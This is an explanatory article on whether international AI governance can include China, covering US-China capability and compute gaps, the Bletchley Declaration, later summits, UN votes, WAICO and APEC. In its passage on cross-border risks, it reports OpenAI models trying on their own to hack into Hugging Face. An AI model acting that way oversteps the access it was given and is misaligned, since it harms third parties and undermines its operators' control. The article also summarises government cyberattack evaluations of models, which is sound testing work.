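# Can international AI governance include China? The Bletchley Declaration and great-power participation in AI safety agreements

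## The two leading AI powers and the kinds of agreement open to them

International AI governance is the body of agreements, institutions and working contacts through which states try to manage the risks of artificial intelligence together. Since 2023, much of that effort has focused on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These models can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, China and the United States both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the dangers of such models. The two countries compete in trade, military power and AI. Whether one arrangement can include both depends a good deal on how close their AI capabilities are and how much each would have to reveal to the other.

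### Who builds frontier AI, and with what

A handful of companies, nearly all American or Chinese, build the strongest AI models. The American leaders are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their main Chinese rivals are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu (maker of the GLM models) and Moonshot AI (maker of Kimi). The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. As of around the end of 2025, every frontier model on that index since 2023 had come from the United States, and Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Developers elsewhere were further back. Mistral Medium 3, a French model released in May 2025, scored about 135. A DeepSeek model from the same month scored 142, and OpenAI's o3, released a month earlier, scored 147.

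Estimates for 2026 are harder to reconcile. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which placed above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in the site Arena's broad ranking of text models and cost 40% less. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) took this as a sign that the American lead might have collapsed. In October, 박 (2026) reported in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* that the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, three points below the best American model. The same month China Daily, a state newspaper with an obvious interest in the answer, put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Yet in late November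 Ahmed (2026) wrote of a lag of up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

Some of this is only a difference of units, since three points on an index and several months can describe the same gap. For example, Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026, the best models that anyone can download trailed the best closed ones by 8 points on its index, or about four months.

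Estimates of the gap also depend on what testers measure. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found Kimi K3 well behind the leading American models at cyberattack. They gave each model 41 real flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser and asked it to turn them into working attacks. The most capable American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. So a model can match its rivals in a contest of written answers and still be far weaker at something a government worries about. Most of the evidence fits a lag of several months in general ability and a wider one in cyberattack.

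The gap in compute is much larger. Compute is the computing work used to train or run AI, which analysts measure in arithmetic operations (FLOP). To compare stocks of different chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts them into "H100-equivalents" by dividing each chip's peak number of operations by that of Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip, and multiplying by the number of chips. A million Google chips that are each 2.3 times as fast as an H100 therefore count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

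According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Smuggling makes China's total uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, which would be roughly a third of that total. Even so, China builds on a smaller scale. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data center in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7% of the capacity of the largest American site. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, which uses Epoch AI's database, shows that the United States and China together account for nearly all the estimated compute behind frontier training, so no third country's absence from an agreement would matter as much.

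Despite the large gap in compute, the gap in ability is surprisingly small. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, an American model released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, though it marks this figure as speculative. Its estimate for Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot released four months later, is 4.2 × 10²⁴. By these estimates, Grok 4 used about 120 times as much compute, but it scored 147 and Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145.

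One explanation for China's apparent progress in AI is distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of this progress rests on capabilities that Chinese developers extracted from American models. But the committee was arguing for countermeasures, and efficient engineering could also explain a good part of the progress, so how much is due to distillation remains unsettled.

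If a limit bound only American companies, Chinese developers with a seven-month lag would reach the frozen frontier in about seven months and could then pass it. If they rely heavily on the American companies' outputs, they would slow down too, and the limit would last longer. A limit that bound only Chinese companies would not affect the frontier. A limit on the most capable AI therefore needs American participation to have any effect, and Chinese participation for that effect to last.

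Most of the leading Chinese models are also open-weight, which means the developer publishes the model's trained parameters (its weights) and anyone can download, alter and run it. A closed model stays on its owner's servers, where the owner can monitor how customers use it and cut off their access. The House committee found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports a UK AISI finding that the gap in cyber skill between open-weight and closed models shrank in 2026. An agreement to keep a dangerous ability from spreading would have to apply to open-weight models before their release, because afterwards nobody can recall them and neither government controls them.

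### Risks that cross borders

ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) noted that both governments have voiced concern about AI. Four kinds of harm from AI could easily spread from one country to another.

The best-documented risk is misuse in cyberattacks. In one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step break-in to a corporate network that had no active defenders, and its safeguards did not prevent the attempts. Another fear is that a model could help someone make or spread a pathogen. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese translation of a study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that DeepSeek's R1 model scored 38.6% on a test of virology skills, against a human average of 22.6%. Loss of control means that an AI system acts in ways its operators did not choose and cannot readily stop. A mild case occurred in July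 2026 when, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, OpenAI models tried on their own to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Military accidents could happen if armed forces rely on AI to identify threats or steer weapons, and two such systems misinterpret each other's actions too quickly for an officer to step in.

### A ladder of commitments

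A political declaration is a statement that governments endorse without taking on legal duties. A treaty creates duties under international law, and in the United States it needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. But legal force doesn't guarantee that compliance can be checked. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, for example, is a treaty that bans a whole class of weapons, yet it has no inspectors. A commitment's value depends at least as much on what it requires a state to reveal or give up as on its legal force, and the options can be roughly ranked by those requirements.

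The least demanding kind of agreement is a shared statement, such as the Bletchley Declaration. Signing one does not require a government to reveal anything it had not already chosen to publish. The government gives up only the ability to deny later that it ever accepted the risk was real.

Regular talks require slightly more of each side. In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI.) Officials who attend reveal what worries them, and their questions may reveal some of what they know. But either side can cancel a meeting at short notice, so the talks barely limit what each can do.

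The third level of agreement is incident notice, a promise to warn the other side when something has gone badly wrong. The two governments announced a channel for this in the same week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that the White House version describes a line for "SI incidents", while the Chinese version describes one for "AI incidents". Neither sentence defines what counts as an incident. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit closed without a formal AI agreement. Still, a working channel would require a government to admit a failure to a rival, perhaps within hours and before it understood the failure itself.

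The next kind of agreement is on common testing standards, where two states agree on how to measure whether a model is dangerous and accept each other's results. The British and American test of Kimi K3 is a small working example between allies, and it suggests what a Chinese-American version would involve. The testers ran the closed American models with their safeguards switched off to see the most they could do. No company gives that access lightly, and no American company would readily give it to Beijing. The testers used private tests as well as public ones, and a good private test of hacking or virology indicates what its author knows about attack. Kimi K3's hosting setup allowed only a selection of tests, so its overall cyber score rests on a single benchmark and has a wider margin of error. Under common standards, each state would also have to accept that its own companies' best model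 might fail a test that a rival helped to write.

Limits on development are a more serious kind of commitment because they require a state to give up a capability, as the Biological Weapons Convention does. For AI, the usual proposal is a cap on training compute, which the figures above show could affect the two countries unevenly. A cap of 10²⁶ operations would have ruled out Grok 4, on Epoch AI's estimate, while still allowing Moonshot to train a model with more than twenty times the training compute of Kimi K2 Thinking. American negotiators would notice that disparity, and their Chinese counterparts would notice that capping the total stock of chips at today's levels would freeze an American lead of about seven to one. Without verification, either cap would also require each side to trust the other to comply.

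Inspection is the most demanding kind of agreement. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, to which both the United States and China belong, international inspectors visit chemical plants to check what their owners have declared. An AI equivalent would require countries to disclose where their large data centers are, how many chips they hold and, hardest of all, what those chips are computing. Outsiders can already learn some of this, as Epoch AI did when it worked out Horinger's capacity partly from satellite images and the size of its cooling equipment. Satellite images don't show what a training run is computing, and an inspector close enough to see this might also learn how the model works or where the building's defenses are weak. Inspection thorough enough to catch cheating may therefore expose secrets that a rival can exploit, a problem called the transparency-security trade-off.

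The order is not strict. An honest report of a serious accident could reveal more than a joint test of a model whose weights are already public. Two governments could also agree on tests without having had a useful conversation about anything else.

### Three meanings of "including China"

People who ask whether AI governance can include China may have any of three things in mind, and the answer changes with each.

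The weakest kind of agreement is attendance. It lets China hear the arguments and object to them, but it commits a state to nothing. A state that attends may also decline to sign. The United States sent its vice president to the Paris AI summit in February 2025 but did not sign the summit's statement.

A stronger form of participation is endorsing a text, as at Bletchley. This puts a government on record, so its own officials and scientists can cite the text at home and other governments can quote it back to that government. Endorsement does not show whether a government has changed what it does.

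In the demanding sense, including China means that it accepts duties others can check. China has done so for chemical weapons, so nothing about the Chinese state rules this out in principle. No AI agreement between Washington and Beijing meets this standard, and the incident channel falls well short of it. Each government has promised a line for reporting serious incidents, but if a year passes without a report, neither can tell from that alone whether the other had no incidents or chose not to report them.

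## How China came to sign the Bletchley Declaration, and what it promised

The AI Safety Summit took place at Bletchley Park, outside London, on November 1 and 2, 2023. Britain had first described it as an event for "like-minded countries", according to Asian Lite's *AI a danger for multilateralism, says Dowden* (2023). But on September 19, soon after news broke of a parliamentary researcher's arrest on suspicion of spying for Beijing, the foreign secretary, James Cleverly, confirmed that China was invited. According to VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit*, he argued that Britain could not protect its public from the risks of AI while excluding one of the leading nations in the technology.

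GovAI's *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* reports that several participants in a discussion before the summit saw a chance to include China that might not come again, because China was likely to be absent from other places where governments discussed AI, such as the OECD and the G7. Britain's AI minister, Viscount Camrose, made a more practical argument in City A.M.'s *UK minister*, saying that the world would not be safe if China used one method of ensuring safety and everyone else used another.

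The UK Parliament's *China* (2023) records that on October 17 the science ministry defended the invitation to China on the ground that the risks of frontier AI were "inherently international in nature". On the same day, the US Department of Commerce tightened its limits on the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Henshall's *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (2023) reports that China's foreign ministry accused Washington of violating the principles of competition and a market economy. The dispute could have given Beijing a reason to stay away from the summit, but on October 18 President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which gave the Chinese delegation something of its own to promote at Bletchley. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4* describes the initiative as China's most comprehensive document on AI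 governance up to then.

On October 26 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, defended the invitation in a speech at the Royal Society, saying there could be "no serious strategy for AI without at least trying to engage" all the leading AI powers (Sunak, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). His predecessor, Liz Truss, published a letter that day asking him to withdraw the invitation. She wrote that Beijing saw AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security" and that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at such a summit (City A.M., *'No reasonable person' can expect China to play by AI rules*). Sunak did not withdraw the invitation. Beijing had accepted, but he told reporters he was not 100% certain that China would attend, according to LBC's *UK will wait and see if China attends AI summit, says Sunak* (2023).

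Truss doubted that China would keep its word, while Sunak thought a strategy without China would miss too much of the problem. Both could be right, and how much Truss's objection mattered depended on what China would be asked to promise at the summit.

### What the governments agreed

In the strongest passage of the *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the participating governments say that the most capable models have a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They attribute this risk to misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They add that nobody fully understands what these models can do, and they are particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The declaration does not mention military AI, through which the United States and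 China could harm each other most directly.

The definition of frontier AI is loose. It covers general-purpose models, and some narrow ones, that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This keeps the definition current as the technology improves, but it sets no number of operations or test score for deciding whether a model qualifies. In 2023 it also affected the United States and China unevenly. Jeffrey Ding, a professor at George Washington University who studies Chinese technology, told Henshall that ChatGPT sometimes beat ErnieBot, its rival from the Chinese company Baidu, even on prompts in Chinese. The governments assigned a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety to developers at the frontier. Read literally, that meant mostly American companies, so China could endorse the sentence without placing much of a burden on its own.

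After describing the risks, the Bletchley Declaration sets out an agenda. The governments will identify risks of shared concern and build a common scientific understanding of them. They will also build "respective risk-based policies", where "respective" means that each country writes its own. To support this work, they resolve to back an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety".

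Almost every promise of action in the declaration is qualified. The phrase "as appropriate" occurs three times and "where appropriate" twice, and two passages allow for "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". On frontier risks, the governments resolve "to identify, understand and as appropriate act", which commits them to studying the risks but lets each government decide for itself whether the promise to act applies.

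The allowance for national circumstances is just as wide. A Chinese draft standard from October 2023, which Concordia AI summarizes, would have required developers to test a chatbot with 1,000 questions and at least 90% of its answers to pass. Violating "socialist core values" was one of the faults to check for. At the summit, the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, pointed to voluntary safety commitments from American companies, according to NBC DFW's *China says it will back global consensus on AI* (2023). These policies are very different in content and aims, but either government could present its own as progress on the Bletchley agenda.

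The request to companies is even weaker. The governments "encourage" them to be open about their plans to measure and limit dangerous capabilities, but do not ask for results.

The Bletchley Declaration does not require the governments that endorsed it to test AI models or make companies test them. It sets no threshold of compute or capability above which action is required. It also has no reporting requirement, so a government that does nothing need not explain why, and it does not provide for inspections or penalties. The closest it comes to a deadline is a line about looking forward to another meeting in 2024. Truss expected China to break whatever it agreed to, but it is hard to say what would count as a breach of the declaration.

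China "signed" the Bletchley Declaration only in the sense that it attended the summit and let its name be listed under the text. Sunak (2023) said in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* that every nation at the summit had signed, and a minister wrote in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that 28 governments had. But the published text has no signature page. It ends with a list of "countries represented", which contains 28 states and the European Union, and a note that New Zealand joined in October 2024. (Some news reports counted 28 parties and others 29, depending on whether they included the EU.) The declaration also has no ratification clause, and no state ratified it, which is normal for a political declaration.

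### Wu Zhaohui's speech

China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice minister of science and technology. At the opening session he shared the stage with Raimondo, whose department had tightened the chip rules fifteen days earlier. She argued that nations could "compete vigorously" and still look for global solutions (Hall and Ray, 2023, *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*). Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, called the Chinese officials' decision to come a "massive" gesture.

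Wu offered more dialogue on AI safety with all sides. Coulter, Sandle and James, reporting for Reuters from the official translation, also quote him as saying that all countries, whatever their size, had "equal rights to develop and use AI", and that the world should make AI technologies available to the public "on open source terms". Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security told Henshall that he heard tension with the United States in both claims. He took the claim about equal rights as an allusion to the chip controls. China benefited from open release, which some people in the West were turning against because they feared that anyone could misuse the most powerful models.

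Neither claim is in the declaration. The closest passages concern the digital divide and helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. The summit reached no common position on open release. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) mentions only a debate about safety risks versus innovation and transparency. The disagreement matters more now that most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight.

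China had already published much of what it endorsed at Bletchley. In Concordia AI's summary, Xi's initiative of October 18 called for AI to remain under human control, for testing based on levels of risk, and for a larger role for developing countries. Xinhua's *China calls for global cooperation at AI safety summit* (2023), the official Chinese account, shows the delegation making the same points at the summit and insisting that development and security deserve equal weight. Signing the declaration took Beijing a little further in two respects. The declaration warned of "catastrophic" harm, and nothing in Concordia AI's summary of the initiative is as stark. Xi's document also placed talks about a new AI institution within the United Nations, whereas Britain hosted the Bletchley summit and chose the guests.

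### The second day

Reporters at the time were confused about China's part in the second day, and the record is still incomplete. The UK government's program, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), had two tracks for November 2. Sunak would meet a small group of governments, companies and experts while Donelan met her international counterparts to agree on next steps. The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI Safety Summit* (2023) did not include China in its list of guests for Sunak's sessions. The deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, had already said that like-minded countries would hold some sessions together and that it "might not be appropriate for China to join".

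Sandle, Coulter and colleagues, also writing for Reuters, reported that day that the Chinese had no part in the second day's talks. Reuters corrected this a day later in *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023), which reported the Chinese science ministry's statement that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting on November 2. Britain had not listed him, and he was missing from the official handshakes and the group photograph. Hall and Ray also report that he attended closed-door meetings of government leaders.

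None of these accounts shows which room Wu was in. Donelan's track seems most likely, because the guest lists for Sunak's sessions don't include China, and CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* notes that the next summit's hosts kept Bletchley's invitation list and invited China only to the ministerial meeting. If so, Wu probably heard discussion of a planned scientific report and of deepfakes in coming elections, the main subjects in the chair's notes on Donelan's roundtable in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023).

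China was not part of the agreement on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the leaders of ten states and the EU, together with ten companies. None of the companies is Chinese, although Alibaba and Tencent attended the summit. The governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders evaluate frontier models built in their countries, before and after release. They planned to share results where it was safe and to work toward common methods and standards. The companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models. None of this was binding, and the statement qualifies commitments with "as appropriate". But it covered models due within a year or so and assigned responsibility for testing them.

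It is more likely that Britain left China out of the testing proposal than that China refused to join. The Chinese ministry declined to tell Reuters why China had not agreed to the proposal, which fits either explanation. But when a reporter asked Sunak why Britain had not invited China to discuss testing, he did not dispute the premise. Sandle and colleagues report that he defended a partial invitation as consistent with Britain's general policy of working with Beijing when it could while guarding against the risks. Dowden's remark also supports exclusion, as does the testing statement's reference to cooperation among governments "with aligned interests".

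China joined one piece of practical work, a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI led by Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor. All the countries present welcomed the report, and Sunak said that every country had committed to nominating experts for it. According to the UK government's summary, participants also discussed turning voluntary commitments into law and requiring proof that a model is safe before its release, but they left both ideas for later summits.

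In the state-run Global Times' *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance* (2023), the Chinese legal scholar Li Zonghui predicted that people would look back on the declaration as the origin of AI governance. But Qin An, a Chinese security specialist, complained in the same article that the like-minded countries were still forming a "small circle" against China.

### What the signature proves

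Western analysts disagreed within days about what the joint signature meant. In Sim's *AI deal shows China and US can work together on tech regulation*, Richard Ghiasy of the Leiden Asia Centre called it "very significant" because the two biggest technology powers had put their differences aside. Drexel strongly disagreed. He told Henshall that anyone who believed the two countries were "coming together on AI from this summit" was overlooking the broader relationship, since Washington had declared "something close to economic war on China" and had just tightened its chip rules. He added that American diplomats often complain that China subordinates shared problems such as climate change, space debris and biological risk to its wider contest with the United States.

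Ding made a more modest case for the summit than Ghiasy did. He thought China's presence was important because China and the United States are the two major developers of frontier models. Drexel could accept that without changing his mind. His main disagreement is with Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, who argued that the two countries could cooperate on a common interest while their relations stayed bad, as Washington and Moscow did over the spread of nuclear weapons. Drexel doubted that even narrow cooperation would last, because he thought Beijing does not keep such issues separate from the wider relationship.

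Bletchley gives Trager some support. China endorsed a joint text about two weeks after the chip rules, on a day when its delegate shared a stage with the official responsible for them. Yet signing required very little of China. A government would have signed if it feared losing control of AI, if it wanted to buy time for its own developers, as Drexel suspected, or if it mainly wanted a platform from which to criticize the chip rules. The signature is therefore weak evidence for any one of these motives.

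The declaration's most dramatic sentence, which uses the word "catastrophic," may also have been among the easiest to agree on. Hall and Ray suggest that many countries can unite more easily around vague long-term risks than around nearer, more divisive problems such as election disinformation.

None of this shows that China would have refused a stricter commitment. The only stronger arrangement at the summit was the testing agreement, and Britain seems to have offered that only to friendly countries. Horsfall, in *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat*, conceded that Truss might well be right about Chinese compliance but still supported the invitation, which seems fair. Bletchley showed that China would sign a statement with the United States, outside the UN, that AI could cause catastrophic harm, including through a loss of control. The summit did not test whether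 China would give anything up to prevent that harm.

The best evidence that Bletchley had an effect came later and concerns Chinese domestic politics more than relations with Washington. For *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents. They concluded that the presence of senior Chinese figures at forums such as Bletchley helped make AI safety a legitimate policy concern in China, though a lower priority than economic growth. A group of well-connected experts then built the China AI Safety and Development Association, which opened in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. The computer scientist Andrew Yao, one of its leading figures, had co-written a paper calling for tighter regulation of advanced AI just before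 the summit, so Bletchley probably made an existing concern easier to voice. Singer and colleagues found that the association mainly represented China abroad and showed few signs of testing models itself. By June 2025 its work had not yet led to substantive safety policy at home, especially rigorous testing of Chinese frontier models.

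## Which multilateral AI agreements China and the United States have joined since

Governments have continued to issue joint texts on AI since Bletchley, but China and the United States have often joined different ones. China was usually the one missing in 2024, and the United States usually has been since early 2025. Both countries accepted eight of the sixteen texts and decisions compared below, but none of those eight requires either country to test a model, disclose information about it or withhold it.

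### The summits after Bletchley

South Korea and Britain hosted the promised follow-up to the Bletchley summit in Seoul in May 2024. On May 21 the leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration. The UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) lists the United States among them, but not China. Six months earlier, 28 governments had signed at Bletchley, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Much of the drop in signatories is due to who was invited. The hosts had invited China only to the ministers' meeting the next day, so Beijing had no chance to refuse the leaders' text.

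China might have refused to sign the Seoul Declaration anyway. In the text published by the Canadian Prime Minister's office, the leaders called for cooperation to "protect and promote democratic values", a phrase that is not in the Bletchley Declaration. They also welcomed an annexed statement on safety science, which led to a network of AI safety institutes.

The ministers' meeting on May 22 was a fairer test because Chinese officials attended. Twenty-seven countries and the EU endorsed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, but China did not. The ministers said they would work toward shared thresholds for when a frontier model would be severely dangerous unless its developer took precautions, for example if it gave real help to someone building a chemical or biological weapon. They hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris. The Bletchley Declaration had nothing so specific,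 so China's decision not to endorse the Seoul statement is the best evidence so far that Beijing holds back when a text on frontier AI becomes more concrete. But this is only one case, and Chinese officials may equally have disliked signing the junior document of a summit that had kept them out of the senior session.

The Chinese company Zhipu went further than its government by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, along with fifteen other developers. The signatories promised to publish thresholds for severe risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments are voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds.

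The two powers reversed positions in Paris in February 2025, when China signed the summit's statement and the United States, like Britain, did not. China Daily (2025) counted 58 countries and two international organizations among the signatories, while HRD, in *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, counted 64 in all. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) applies only to civil uses of AI. Its priorities, as HRD lists them, include open and trustworthy AI, good effects on jobs, sustainability and more coordination in international governance. It does not include the thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul, and Krishnamurthy (2025) reported in *AI Action Summit* that the summit sidelined discussion of AI risks.

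So the United States rejected a statement with weaker safety language than the Bletchley Declaration, which it had endorsed. Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation in his Paris speech. The British government made nearly the opposite complaint, that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal enough with national security. China Daily, which is state-run, quoted analysts who thought the American refusal made Xi's 2023 initiative more relevant.

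A year later, 86 countries, including the United States and China, and two international organizations endorsed the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact, The National (2026) reported. Three more countries joined afterwards. The declaration came out late on February 21, a day behind schedule, according to Fortune (2026).

The declaration was easy to sign. In the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, the governments agree to build shared understanding "while respecting national sovereignty". They also "take note" of a charter on spreading access to AI, which they describe as voluntary and non-binding. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the declaration. MeriTalk's *US Backs New Delhi AI Pact Emphasizing Innovation, Voluntary Safeguards* (2026) interpreted the American signature as support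 for voluntary safety measures and faster innovation. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, had just told the summit that Washington totally rejected global governance of AI, so he evidently did not consider the declaration an example of it.

### The United Nations

UN General Assembly resolutions are recommendations, so a state that votes for one takes on no legal duty. In 2024 China and the United States each sponsored a resolution on AI and supported the other's. The Assembly adopted the American one on March 21, by consensus according to China News Service, which described it as the Assembly's first resolution on AI. Mills (2026), in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*, counts more than 120 co-sponsors and notes that the resolution calls for the protection of human rights at every stage of an AI system's life. It also calls on states to stop using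 systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law. This is a firm demand, but each government judges for itself which of its systems fail that test, and neither China nor the United States has announced finding any.

China's resolution followed on July 1, with the United States as a co-sponsor. It dealt with capacity-building, the UN's term for helping poorer countries acquire the skills, computing power and data to use AI.

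That September, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, again without a vote, and agreed in it to set up two bodies. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 40 experts who are to assess the evidence on AI's effects and publish a yearly report that recommends no policies. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting open to all member states. The Assembly settled their terms in a resolution in August 2025, when Donald Trump was president, and his government also let it pass without a vote.

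The United States changed course in February 2026, when the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's members. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against. China, Russia, and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Although the panel is not allowed to make recommendations, the United States objected to the UN having any role in AI.

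By November 2026 more countries had sided with the United States. Russia brought a draft resolution to the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions. According to RAPSI, a Russian legal news agency, the draft supports the work of the panel and the Dialogue. *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after American and European objections. Mills (2026), in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*, sees a deep split over who has the authority to write AI rules, which may be too simple a reading. European governments had voted for the panel nine months earlier, so some of the 57 were probably objecting to Russia's sponsorship as much as to the text. The draft still needs the approval of the full Assembly.

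The Security Council also held a briefing on AI on September 23, 2026. At a briefing, members listen to speakers and state their positions but do not negotiate commitments.

### China's initiative becomes an organization

Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative began as a statement of Chinese principles that no other government had to accept or reject, but it now has an institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025, and Xi repeated the proposal that autumn at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit (Business Recorder, 2025). On July 16, 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the founders; the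 United States is not a member.

Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, calls the agreement a treaty, which would give it a stronger legal form than any agreement described so far, but its content is much weaker. Xinhua lists its aims as promoting cooperation and ensuring that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". These aims include no duty to test models, report accidents or admit inspectors. Even a strict WAICO rule would bind China but not the United States.

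To explain China's appeal to developing countries, Mills cites a UN advisory body's finding that 118 of the 193 member states, most of them in the Global South, had no part in any of seven major AI governance initiatives. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended WAICO's launch. He called the organization a "natural development" of Xi's initiative and said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern the technology, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Beijing also still supports a role for the UN. In October 2026 it issued "Global Governance: Xiong'an Vision", which, in Mills' account, argues for rules centered on the UN and more open-source cooperation with developing countries.

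### APEC, where both sign and Trump objects

China and the United States both joined the AI initiative that APEC leaders adopted in Gyeongju, South Korea, on November 1, 2025, although Trump had left the gathering before the leaders' summit. APEC has 21 members around the Pacific, including Russia. It works by consensus, and its commitments are voluntary.

Most of APEC (2025) concerns skills, investment and the spread of AI through the economy. Unlike the Bletchley Declaration, it includes a schedule. The leaders provide for a progress review every year and a final one in 2030, and they encourage members to share what they have done. The reviews can do little to embarrass members, because the underlying actions are voluntary. Still, the United States and China have both accepted a reporting cycle on AI, and neither seems to have seen it as a threat.

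China chaired the meeting of APEC's digital ministers in Chengdu in July 2026. In their statement (APEC, 2026), the ministers acknowledged several risks, including "deliberate misuse of AI", but expressed "deep concern" about only one of them, online scams. The statement does not mention catastrophic harm or loss of control, both prominent at Bletchley. The ministers also encouraged support for open-source models with strong security assurance. China has gained some ground here, since Wu Zhaohui had not got open release into the Bletchley text.

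The leaders met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, and Trump used his speech to reject global rules. Reports differ on his exact words. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which draws on White House pool reports, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026) and Anadolu's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) both have "globalist regulation". The two phrases sound alike, and the second fits what his officials had been saying for over a year. The difference matters because opposing all robust regulation rules out much more than objecting to rules made by international bodies. In the same speech, he called AI "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

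Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), but his address to the APEC leaders was mostly about growth. IANS reports that he urged members to use AI to upgrade their industries and offered $20 million for APEC cooperation. On the day of Trump's speech, the leaders adopted the *APEC Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity* (Xinhua, 2026). The United States could have blocked the statement because APEC decides by consensus.

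### Military AI

Most of these texts do not cover military AI, so governments have discussed it elsewhere. The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. China and the United States both endorsed the first summit's "call to action", which invited states to write national policies on military AI. They did so nine months before the Bletchley Declaration, which was therefore not the first AI declaration both had endorsed.

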